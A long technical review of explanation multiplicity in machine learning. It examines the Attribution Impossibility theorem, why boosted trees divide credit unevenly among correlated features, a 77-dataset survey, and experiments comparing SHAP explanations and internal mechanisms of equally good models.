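The ruling doesn't prescribe an explainer or mention Shapley values or Rashomon sets. But it requires the company to explain what it applied in practice, which rules out describing another model that would have scored customers equally well. An average over many such models would also fall short, since it might credit records that the company's model never used. Hancox-Li's point that people should learn about the alternatives is a reason to add information about other models to the explanation of this one, not to replace it.

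In the registry example, if the company used f and the first registry's figure was wrong, an equal split between the registries would suggest that both entries had lowered the customer's score. The customer could spend months disputing the second entry, which had no effect on the score. An explanation of (x1, 0) would point to the right record. A customer of a company that used g would need to check the second entry instead, even though f and g agree on everyone whose records match.

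## A proof that no ranking of features can meet every demand

A lender that uses model f and a lender that uses model g owe their customers different explanations, even though the two models give every applicant the same score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that once two good models rank some pair of features in opposite orders, no single list of the most important features can both be right for every good model and rank every pair of features, as many analysts would like.

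### The three demands and the proof

Let φⱼ(f) be the importance that an explainer gives feature j in model f. Caraker and colleagues mostly use the average size of the feature's SHAP values over many inputs. Write j ≻ k if a ranking places j above k. No ranking can place each of two features above the other, so j ≻ k and k ≻ j never hold together. The demands are:

- The ranking is faithful to model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
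- The ranking is the same for all models if ≻ does not change when the model does. The authors call this "stable", although it concerns different models and not similar inputs.
- The ranking is decisive if, for every pair of different features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j. The authors call this "complete".

The theorem assumes only that there are two models f and f′ with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Models A and B from the loan example are such a pair for one applicant, since A gives more credit to income than to savings and B does the reverse. The proof is short:

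1. Suppose some ranking meets all three demands.
2. Because it is decisive, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j. Take j ≻ k. (For k ≻ j, exchange f and f′ in what follows.)
3. Because it is the same for all models, j ≻ k also holds when the model is f′.
4. But φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′), so faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j.
5. Both cannot hold, so no such ranking exists.

With faithfulness defined this way, step 2 is unnecessary. Faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so the first two demands conflict even without decisiveness. A tie would not resolve the conflict, because it would omit a difference present in both models.

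Decisiveness matters only if faithfulness has a weaker meaning, that the ranking never contradicts the model. Under this meaning, if j ≻ k, then φⱼ(f) is at least as large as φₖ(f). A ranking that ties j and k then meets the first two demands and fails only decisiveness. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning later, when they don't count a tie as an error because it asserts no order.

They also compare their result with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can combine voters' rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions, but they concede that Arrow's theorem is much deeper. A single fixed ranking obviously can't agree with two models that contradict each other, whereas in Arrow's theorem the collective ranking can depend on every voter's ranking, and the conditions still conflict. The practical importance of the attribution theorem therefore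 depends on how often good models rank features in opposite orders.

### Why opposite rankings are common

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model f gives x1 more importance than x2, we can build a model f′ that swaps the two inputs before passing them to f. Then f′ has the same loss as f over the whole population, but the two importances are swapped, so x2 ranks above x1. In the earlier linear example, this turns the weights (1, 0) into (0, 1), and both models have a loss of 1.025.

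The argument requires that the features have the same relationship to the outcome and to all other features, that the model class contain the exchanged model, and that f not already treat the features equally. The explainer must also treat features alike whatever their names or positions. Most common model classes allow the exchange, including linear models, neural networks and collections of trees, but exact symmetry in the data is much rarer.

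The theorem does not require correlated features, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as one of the few ways to avoid its conclusion. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated in the linear example, weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) would both be well inside the Rashomon set. Correlation matters because it allows opposite rankings of features that are not equally important. For a tolerance ε, the set contains models that rank the features in either order as long as the true weights differ by less than √(2ε/(1 − ρ)). With ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.32 for uncorrelated features and 1.41 for a correlation of 0.95.

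The paper's simulations with boosted trees show the same pattern. For two features with equal effects, the order flipped about half the time whether the correlation was 0.5 or 0.99. When the effects differed by 0.2, it never flipped at a correlation of 0.5 but still flipped 50% of the time at 0.99.

In a real dataset of breast tumour measurements, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons across 50 models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped in only 2%. Some of the flips came from the test data, since each model had its own split of the patients. The share of all feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% was 23% with one fixed test set, down from 37% with different splits.

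Training will not necessarily produce opposite models, even though they exist. With unlimited data, ordinary linear regression would return the weights (0.5, 0.5) every time, which is a tie, even though the Rashomon set still contains models with either order. Caraker and colleagues argue that a random training procedure that treats both features alike will produce each order half the time. This requires that the two importances are never exactly equal, and they call their argument for that step informal. The step can't hold in general, because in their simplified account of boosted trees, two features from a group of three or more often tie when a third feature has received most of the credit. Ties do not affect the core theorem, which needs only one model with each order.

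Training also needs some source of variation. XGBoost is fully deterministic if every tree uses all the rows and columns, and in that case all 50 seeds tested gave the same ranking. Rankings could still change with a new batch of data or different settings.

### How unevenly boosted trees divide the credit

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree tries to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of ρ and the first tree happens to choose x1. That tree then accounts for much of the signal that the features share. Of the variation in x2, only the fraction 1 − ρ² is independent of x1, so x2 has less left to offer the later trees. Caraker and colleagues call x1 the first mover. They assume that among T trees the two features are chosen

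T/(2 − ρ²) times for x1 and (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²) times for x2.

They also assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. The ratio of x1's importance to x2's is then 1/(1 − ρ²). With 100 trees and ρ = 0.9, x1 would get 84 splits and x2 would get 16, a ratio of 5.26. In XGBoost models with ten features in two correlated groups of five, the observed ratios at high correlations were mostly much smaller than predicted.

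| Depth of the trees | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for any depth | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 (a single split) | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The paper gives a plausible correction for trees with one split. A single split records only whether a feature is above or below some value, which for a normally distributed feature captures 2/π, or about 64%, of its variation. Replacing ρ² with 0.64·ρ² gives a ratio of about 2.1 at ρ = 0.9, close to the observed 1.99.

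The correction does not extend to deeper trees. A tree of depth 3 can split on the same feature repeatedly, so it should capture more of that feature's signal and move the ratio towards 5.26, but the observed ratio was only 1.30. The paper's explanation is that the lower splits of each tree use the other features in the group, which spreads the credit. At depth 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the ratio was 2.23, while the formula predicts 1.10, so something other than correlation must have caused most of the imbalance.

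The table also shows split counts, not SHAP values. On the breast tumour data, the importance per split varied between models by about 35% of its average for one-split trees and 66% for depth-6 trees. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at ρ = 0.95 and depth 3 it is almost eight times too high.

The general mechanism has better support than the formula. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, compared ways of producing attributions from boosted trees. One very long sequence of trees gave the least reproducible attributions, although it had as many trees in total as an ensemble of separately trained models. This result would be expected if dependence between successive trees makes the imbalance worse.

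For lasso, the regression that drops most features, Caraker and colleagues state that the ratio is infinite for any correlation above zero. This relies on the overly strong assumption that lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. Suppose lasso adds a penalty of λ·(|w1| + |w2|) to the loss in the linear example with ρ = 0.95. With unlimited data and a small λ, it gives both features a weight of 0.5 − λ/3.9. For λ = 0.1, each weight is 0.474 and the ratio is 1. Correlation alone therefore does not force lasso to drop one of the two features, though it may well do so when a small sample happens to favour the other.

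Random forests train each tree independently, so no feature gains a lasting advantage from being chosen first. The paper argues that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees T grows, with deviations of about 1/√T, but it doesn't test this or the lasso result in experiments. Even a ratio close to 1 wouldn't stop the flips. One forest might give two features importances of 0.201 and 0.199 and the next forest the reverse, which would completely reverse their order in a ranking even though their importances barely changed.

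### A survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common flips are, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets from scikit-learn and the standard benchmark collection OpenML CC-18. On each dataset they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds. Each model had 50 trees of depth 4, and each tree used a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. For every model, they averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values over the same 500 rows. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, they counted how many of the 20 models ranked the pair against the majority. A dataset counted as affected if at least one pair had more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20) in the minority.

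Of the 77 datasets, 71 had such correlated pairs, and 52, or 68%, were affected. The share depended heavily on the number of features.

| Number of features | Datasets | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

A sample of 20 models can easily miss disagreement about a pair. If the true minority share for a pair is 10%, the chance of seeing at least 3 dissenting models among the 20 is only 32%. The chance is 60% for a true share of 15% and 79% for 20%. The paper therefore concludes that 68% is a lower bound and that the true figure is probably between 75% and 85%.

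This conclusion does not account for errors in the other direction. A pair with a true share of 5% should not count, but it has a 7.5% chance of producing 3 dissenting models. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and their results were independent, at least one would cross the threshold about 90% of the time. The pairs are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still explain part of the jump from 35% to 93%. The survey may therefore have overcounted datasets with many features and missed some with few.

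A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair of features flips, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of feature rankings are useless. In a separate test, data on house prices in California had one flipping pair out of 28. Data on LendingClub loans had none, despite three correlated groups, because the features in each group differed clearly in importance. When the survey was repeated on eight datasets with other settings for the trees, between four and six were affected. Flips are evidently common in benchmark data, but 68% is a rough estimate of how common.

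### What the computer checked and what the authors assumed

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The core theorem uses no axioms about how models behave and assumes only that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. They also used Lean to verify the exchange argument for interchangeable features, given that argument's conditions.

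The results about particular kinds of models depend on further assumptions. An early version of the work had 305 checked theorems and 16 axioms, and the authors' code repository now has 357 theorems and 6 axioms. These six state that

- trained models exist;
- each model has a dominant feature;
- every feature is dominant in some model;
- the splits a feature gets when the dominant feature belongs to another group depend only on the groups;
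- importance is a positive constant times the number of splits;
- the trained models have a probability distribution.

The formula for the number of splits used to be an axiom and is now the definition of "number of splits" in the code, so the proof has fewer axioms but still assumes the formula. Lean verifies that the ratio 1/(1 − ρ²) follows from this definition, but not that XGBoost splits its trees that way, and the observed ratios show that XGBoost usually doesn't. The claim about random forests is supported only by a written argument, not a Lean proof.

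Translating the work into Lean was still useful because it showed that two of the original axioms led to contradictions, which informal review had missed. One of these axioms stated that every collection of models is balanced, meaning that each feature is dominant equally often. This is false for a collection that contains the same model several times.

### Do conditional Shapley values avoid the conflict?

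Caraker and colleagues claim that switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the conflict when two features have equal causal effects and the same position in the causal structure. Conditional SHAP is the version of Shapley values that accounts for correlation between features.

The claim is nearly right. The exchange argument applies to any explainer that treats features alike, including conditional SHAP, so a model in which x1 ranks first still has a counterpart in which x2 ranks first. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, the order does flip between the two models, although the difference is too small to matter to most readers. But if the columns are exact copies, conditional SHAP gives them equal credit in every model, so no two models rank them in opposite orders and the theorem does not apply.

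The experiments add little to this argument. They compared two modes of the SHAP software, and the paper acknowledges that one of them, called "interventional", does not exactly implement conditional SHAP. Interventional calculations of the kind that Janzing and colleagues defend break the correlation between features, which is the opposite of what the claim is about.

The results are also inconsistent about how large a difference in effects stops the flips. In one set of simulations with a correlation of 0.9, flips persisted at a difference of 0.7 and disappeared only at 1.0. In a finer set with the same correlation, they disappeared at 0.2. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither value is a safe threshold for trusting a ranking.

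### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends only on the order of features, not on how far apart their weights are. By that standard, models with weights of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) conflict just as much as models with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a loan applicant, the first conflict is trivial, but the second could change which record the applicant disputes. Readers can see this difference if an analyst reports the attributions themselves instead of only their ranks.

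A ranking can also avoid the conflict by leaving some pairs of features undecided, as averages over many models and partial orders do. This isn't possible when a question must be answered yes or no. If x1 raises the prediction in one good model and lowers it in another, as at the two tips of the ellipse, neither "yes" nor "no" to "does x1 raise the prediction?" is faithful to both models. Caraker and colleagues call this stronger conflict a bilemma, and the only remedy is to allow an answer such as "it depends on the model".

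They also divide all possible methods into two groups. One gives faithful and decisive explanations of single models, and the other averages over many models and leaves interchangeable features tied. This division covers only methods that return one definite ranking, so it excludes methods that return a probability for each order or a range of possible ranks.

The map's measure of unfaithfulness also favours averages. It is the chance that a ranking contradicts a randomly chosen good model, so an explanation that is perfectly faithful to one model, in the usual sense, gets the worst possible score, 1/2, for a pair of interchangeable features.

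The theorem does not determine which demand to give up. The authors favour a shared ranking with ties, including for letters that tell people why a lender refused them. In their simulation of 6,602 refused applicants and 25 models, different models would have given 43.2% of the applicants different main reasons. They propose a letter that names income and the debt-to-income ratio jointly. But if the lender's model used only income, this letter would misstate the reason for the refusal. For debugging a model in use, the authors recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning that the order could change after retraining. A refused applicant also needs to know what one particular model did, so the same advice should apply. A scientist looking for causes of disease has more reason to accept the ties.

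### A limit on explaining a single model

Giving up agreement across models does not make every attribution informative. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what an attribution can reveal about one fixed model. The result covers explainers that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, not that they decide every pair. Linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For neural networks and other moderately rich classes of models, using such explainers to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

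Two models with one feature show how this can happen. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with a baseline input of 0. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete explainer must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. If x is an applicant's income, no one can tell from the attribution alone whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output.

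Caraker and colleagues summarize this earlier work by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues show that having both does not guarantee a useful answer, a problem that would remain even if a task had only one good model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for individual features can fail to describe very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The related result by Bilodeau and colleagues needs a model class that contains complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that attributions to groups of features can describe the simple functions correctly, much as treating x1 and x2 as one group worked in the linear example.

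## What experiments find when equally good models are explained

Caraker and colleagues' survey across 77 datasets shows that good models often rank features in different orders, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models. The explainer can also add differences, because it samples at random or because it explains an output that has no effect on the decision. Experiments on equally good models therefore need controls before researchers can attribute a difference between explanations to the models.

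### Separating the models from the explainer

| Control | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run the explainer several times on one model | The explainer's random sampling may cause the difference |
| Compare only inputs where the predictions agree | Different predictions may need different explanations anyway |
| Use data or models in which the relevant features are known | The explainer may misdescribe every model |
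| Change the data after training | The difference between the models may have no effect on what they do |

The effect of random sampling can be calculated. Suppose an analyst runs an explainer several times on each of many equally good models and records the score of one feature. Let V be the variance of the true scores between models, and N the variance that sampling adds on each run. If the two are independent, then

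average squared difference between two runs on one model = 2N

average squared difference between runs on two models = 2N + 2V.

In a hypothetical case, the squared difference between two scores for income averages 18 squared percentage points when the explainer is rerun on one model, and 26 when the scores come from different models. Then 2V = 26 − 18 = 8, so the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across models. Without the reruns, an analyst would have estimated that standard deviation at √13, or 3.6 points. Averaging each model's score over many runs also reduces the noise, but it can't remove an error that the explainer repeats every time.

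*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. It keeps the input fixed, repeats the whole process from training to explanation with different random seeds, and distinguishes randomness in training from randomness in the background data, which SHAP uses to fill in absent features. The paper uses the term "explanation multiplicity" when a large enough share of pairs of explanations differ by more than a threshold that the analyst sets by comparison with randomized baselines. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes differences caused by the background data alone.

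The noise from random sampling can be large. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) compared logistic regressions trained on gene activity with similar settings. Two such regressions shared 93–95% of their top 50 genes under SHAP, which involves no sampling for this type of model, but only 62–78% under LIME, which samples at random. The gap isn't all noise, because the two explainers also measure slightly different things. Still, an analyst who used only LIME could easily have mistaken the low overlap for a difference between the models.

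Some overlap is also expected by chance. On average, two random rankings of n features share a fraction k/n of their top k, so the top 25% of two unrelated rankings overlap by 25%.

### Earlier studies

Researchers have reported for several years that explanations differ between equally good models. Apicella and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Watson and others in which the explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients changed when only the training settings were changed, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Watson's group also measured the quality of the explanations, to separate differences caused by the models from those caused by the explanation methods.

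According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), Müller and others (2023) controlled the predictions more strictly. They trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset, and the explanations still disagreed considerably. Different predictions on that dataset therefore can't be the cause, but the models may still have differed on other inputs.

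In the same year, Poiret and others found that explanations within a Rashomon set became more alike as training data increased. We would expect this from the earlier linear example, where more observations reduced the uncertainty about how to divide the weight between x1 and x2.

The problem also occurs in language models. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert start from the finding that word-by-word relevance scores change with the randomness of training. They argue that box plots can show this sensitivity, but that comparing many settings requires a numerical measure.

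### Which random choices change the explanation

Training involves several random choices, and most studies change them all at once. Apicella and colleagues, who varied the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout one at a time, also compared the networks' explanations. They added a pool of 100 networks in which all three varied, and used five datasets:

- ISOLET, with 617 sound measurements of spoken letters;
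- a set of handwritten digits, with 64 features;
- Waveform, with 21 features;
- the image collections Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The first three went to small networks with two hidden layers, and the images to a 20-layer ResNet.

They kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, and repeated the analysis for ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. They compared pairs of networks on inputs that both assigned to the same class, and measured how much the two networks' top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features overlapped. The explainers were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. None of these methods uses random sampling, so reruns on one network would give the same result.

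On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally had the lowest overlap. Networks that differed only in the order of the examples or in dropout had higher overlap, and the pool in which everything varied resembled the pool with different starting weights. The ranking changed only between conditions with similar overlap. All four explainers gave consistent trends, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of one explainer.

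The starting weights therefore seem to strongly influence which features a network ends up using. However, all networks in the pools that varied the order of training examples or dropout began from the same weights, so those results show only how far networks spread from one set of starting weights. A different set might give a different overlap.

Explanations did not always agree less when there were more good models. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, yet their explanations agreed less about the features. On the image data, raising the tolerance admitted many more networks but barely changed the overlap.

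This is possible because the overlap is an average over pairs. Unlike ambiguity, it can go up or down after adding a model to the set, depending on whether the new model resembles the others. So the size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its explanations differ.

The source of randomness mattered less for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental agreement may be more likely for images because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, while the top 10% of a table contains only a few features. This difference in size can't explain a higher average overlap, since the overlap expected by chance is about 10% in both cases. They also suggest, more plausibly, that image networks learn similar low-level visual features from any starting point. Their experiment can't test this because the image and tabular networks differed in both data and architecture.

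The pools also had to be large. Apicella and colleagues' estimates of the share of networks within tolerance typically had a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points with samples of 10 networks, and 3.2 with samples of 100. Smaller experiments can still show that a difference exists. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), which studies networks that process images as a set of patches, sorts them into aligned, inverted and unexplainable ones. In one configuration, three seeds produced one network of each kind even though the training data had the same distribution, but three networks are too few to estimate how often this happens.

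### Whether explanations form separate groups

Two explanations can differ because all models vary a little, or because training leads to one of a few quite different solutions. Bensmail tried to tell these cases apart by training models repeatedly on the same data and clustering their explanations. Each explanation was the model's average SHAP values over test cases near the boundary between the two classes.

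In a version from February 2026, the results depended on the dataset. Networks that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements formed a single group. In each of five data splits, the 200 networks that predicted whether an adult earned more than $50,000 formed two groups. The smaller group contained roughly 34–41% of the networks, and accuracy stayed close to 85% throughout.

The groups differed most clearly in their use of capital gains, which lowered the prediction strongly in one group and only weakly in the other. For one person, networks from the two groups gave probabilities of 50.0% that differed by only 0.01 percentage points, but their attributions differed considerably. Such close agreement between the outputs makes this better evidence than a matching label would be.

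The evidence for separate groups is weaker. Bensmail measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means complete separation, and the income networks scored between 0.41 and 0.57. But points spread evenly along a line, with no gaps, would score about 0.63 if split at the middle. The networks' scores are therefore compatible with a continuous range of explanations.

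One of Bensmail's own examples had this form. For logistic regressions on the tumour data, changing a single setting moved the explanations along a continuous path, but the algorithm still split the path into two groups. For a stricter check in a later version of the paper, Bensmail shuffled the labels and ran the same clustering procedure, which still found two groups on average. Bensmail concludes that the number of groups is not evidence on its own. The later analysis mostly follows explanations along such a path, which doesn't require dividing them into groups.

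### What an average leaves out

The later version uses logistic regressions on the activity of 1,000 genes in tumours and normal tissue. A setting called C controls how strongly training penalizes large weights, with smaller values giving a stronger penalty. Each value of C has exactly one best set of weights, so random seeds don't affect the result. Models from the two ends of the range of C agreed on 99% of predictions. Some genes were important at every value of C, but others were important only under a strong penalty or only under a weak one.

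Analysts often try several values of C and average the resulting explanations. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each averaged the explanations of 100 models, from ten data splits and ten values of C, and reported the top 50 genes. Bensmail then repeated the simulation with the values of C centred elsewhere.

| Centre of the range of C | C of the model most like the average | Genes specific to the strongest penalties that the report recovered (of 11) | Genes specific to weak penalties that the report recovered (of 4) |
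|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The average mainly reflects the models the analyst sampled most. Average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points between ranges centred at 0.01 and at 10, too little to justify preferring either. The genes that mattered everywhere appeared in every report. But if two analysts using these ranges set aside the 25 shared genes and picked the next ten for further study, their lists would share only 2.4 genes on average.

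An average can also describe a model that doesn't exist. With a range from 0.01 to 10, 43 of the 50 simulated analysts reported a list that combined more of the genes typical of both penalties than any of the 100 models that the analyst had trained, tested and averaged. Each gene on the list was important in at least one of those models.

Correlated genes may be why the explanations differ. Bensmail found that duplicating one signal in a synthetic dataset was enough to produce multiple explanations. When the real genes were compressed into uncorrelated components, the explanations merged into one group. But compression also discards information, so this does not prove that correlation caused the original differences.

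Averages can also hide small groups of models whose explanations differ from the rest. Bensmail trained 100 neural networks on each of 100 splits of the same gene data, changing only the seed. In 79 splits, a few networks (3.1 on average) had SHAP attributions that pointed in nearly the opposite direction from the rest. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. If 97 explanations were identical and 3 were exactly reversed, the average similarity between pairs would be 0.88. The average could be the same if every pair were fairly similar.

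Even such a reversal can occur between networks that make the same decisions. These networks compute a score for each of the two classes, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose one network gives class 1 a score of x1 and class 0 a score of 0, while another gives them −x1 and −2·x1. The difference is x1 in both networks, so they return the same probabilities for every input. But an explainer applied to the class 1 score would give x1 attributions of opposite sign in the two networks.

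Bensmail applied SHAP to the score of class 1 and LIME to its probability, and LIME showed no reversed group in any split. The reversal may therefore come from the choice of output to explain. An experiment that compares equally good models should explain the probability or the difference between the scores, because a single score can vary without affecting the decision.

### Models with very different gene lists

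Bensmail also rebuilt Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow for predicting whether tumours would resist radiation. The data covered 915 tumours and 22,835 genes. Bensmail trained the model on 20 different samples of the patients and listed the top 50 genes each time. Two lists had only about nine genes in common.

Each model had its own test patients, so the difference could have come from explaining different people. To check this, Bensmail used patients who appeared in more than one test set and compared lists based on 40 patients each.

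| What differed | Typical number of shared genes in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Only the patients | 47 |
| Only the model | 10 |
| Both | 9 |

The model accounted for nearly all of the difference. The explainer could have added only limited random noise, because noise that varied from patient to patient would have lowered the overlap in the top row, which compares lists from the same model. An error that SHAP repeated for every patient would not show up in that row.

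This is strong evidence that the models differed, but weaker evidence about equally good models. Their scores for separating resistant from other tumours ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that range must come from the small test sets of 183 patients, but some models may really have been better. The models were also trained on different patients, and the comparison was not limited to patients for whom their predictions agreed.

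An average over the 20 models was a poor summary of them. The closest single model shared 23 of the top 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene appeared in the top 50 of all 20 models. In the previous experiment, which used logistic regressions, the closest model shared 41 or 42 of the 50.

Longer lists overlapped more. With 500 genes per model, two lists shared about 366 genes on average. Bensmail attributes the increase to the length of the lists, but length can't be the whole explanation, since two random lists of 500 from this dataset would share only about 11. Many genes may have had an attribution of zero, and the software may have filled the rest of each list with the same unused genes. A study that reports long lists should therefore state how many features had any effect on the model.

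### Differences between types of model

Spieker and colleagues studied models that had to link a car's action, such as steering left while driving slowly, to the object in the driving scene that caused it. Their data consisted of 2,131 scenes in which people had labelled the relevant objects. One set of models used gradient boosting and processed the car together with one other object at a time. The other set were graph neural networks, which process all objects and their relations at once.

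The researchers trained 100 boosting models and 116 graph networks, and kept those that performed at least 95% as well as the best model of the same type. This left all 100 boosting models and 32 graph networks. They then used SHAP to rank features such as distance and direction of movement, and found that the rankings differed substantially between models in the same set. They conclude that the ambiguity comes from the problem and not just from a particular kind of model.

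That conclusion is plausible, because using an interpretable model does not remove the correlations in the data. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture. The boosting models were all within 2% of each other, while the graph networks could be up to 5% below the best. The graph networks also had information about the rest of the scene, which the boosting models did not.

One of the measures needs care too. Spieker and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement about whether a feature is in the top k with the agreement expected by chance:

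kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

They cite a version that treats "relevant" and "not relevant" as equally likely, which sets chance agreement at 0.5. But with about 40 features, most fall outside the top 5, so two random rankings would agree on a given feature with probability (5/40)² + (35/40)² = 0.78. Setting chance at 0.5 therefore gives unrelated rankings a kappa of 0.56. Their kappa would be 0.90 at k = 1 and would fall to 0 only at k = 20. For short lists, this version of kappa can make agreement look much better than it is.

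Their other measure, Kendall's W, compares complete rankings and is less affected. It is 1 if all models rank the features identically. For random rankings it averages 1 divided by the number of models, which is 0.01 for the boosting models and 0.03 for the graph networks.

Boosting doesn't always lead to disagreement. On the gene data from tumours and normal tissue, Bensmail trained boosted trees with different seeds and random samples of rows and columns. Their SHAP explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks. The boosted trees also reproduced most of the genes typical of logistic regression with a strong penalty, but none of those typical of a weak penalty. The type of model evidently matters, but an analyst can't use a result from one dataset to predict what will happen on another.

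### Policies that act identically until conditions change

Comparisons of predictions usually cover only a sample of inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) instead checked every state that a model could reach. They studied policies, which are models that choose an action in each state of an environment. In their illustration, one policy might rely mainly on the fuel level and another on the position, even though their actions always match.

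The procedure was as follows:

1. Calculate the best policy for a goal with a program called Storm, and record its action in every state.
2. Train several neural networks with different seeds to imitate these actions.
3. For each network, use a program called COOL-MC to work out every relevant state that the network can reach and the probability of each transition.
4. Keep only networks for which these states and probabilities are identical.
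5. Rank each network's features by the slope of its output, and select networks whose rankings differ.

Watching the policies act could not have established this as reliably, because chance events can make the same policy succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Comparing outcomes could therefore give the wrong answer about whether two policies are identical.

Gross and colleagues found policies with identical behaviour but different feature rankings. When they changed the environment in ways that had not occurred during training, an ensemble of several policies was more robust than individual policies.

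The result under changed conditions helps show that the policies differed. If they had all computed the same function, an ensemble would always have chosen the same action as any one of its members and could not have done better, so at least some policies must have chosen different actions in some of the new situations. D'Amour and colleagues reasoned similarly when they tested identically trained models on harder data, but their models had only scored similarly beforehand, while these policies had acted identically.

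The feature rankings are less reliable. The states consist of whole numbers, so the slope measures the response to changes smaller than any that can occur in the environment. The rankings also averaged over all states in the training data, while the check in step 3 covered only the states that a policy could reach, so some of the difference in rankings may come from states where the policies would have acted differently.

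Researchers could test the rankings directly by using them to make predictions. If one policy relies on fuel and another on position, an error in the fuel reading should disrupt the first policy more often. Policies with identical rankings could serve as a control. If they diverged under new conditions as much as policies with different rankings, the explainer would have missed differences that mattered, and agreement between explanations would not guarantee that two policies work alike.

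## Shared and different mechanisms inside neural networks

Gross and colleagues proved that some policies acted identically, but their only evidence of how each policy chose its actions was feature rankings. Researchers can sometimes read much of a small network's computation from its weights, which lets them check more directly whether models that behave alike also compute their outputs in similar ways.

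### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network as features connected by weights into circuits. A feature here is a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons, not an input column, and it responds to something recognizable, such as a curve or a dog's head. The paper's universality hypothesis is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

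Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different architectures. The same networks also had neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. But the researchers call this evidence anecdotal and don't know whether such simple features are typical. They also warn that two different features can be highly correlated. For example, a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs.

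If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look them up in each new model. An explainer that searched for common components would describe every network correctly, because every network would contain them. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one, and an explainer that reported only common components would omit much of what each model does.

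### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition starts again from zero at some number p, as hours do on a clock. For p = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on this task with p = 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so an analyst can check that two networks give the same answer to all of them. The lenders' models f and g, by contrast, matched only on real applicants.

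Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle:

E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p.

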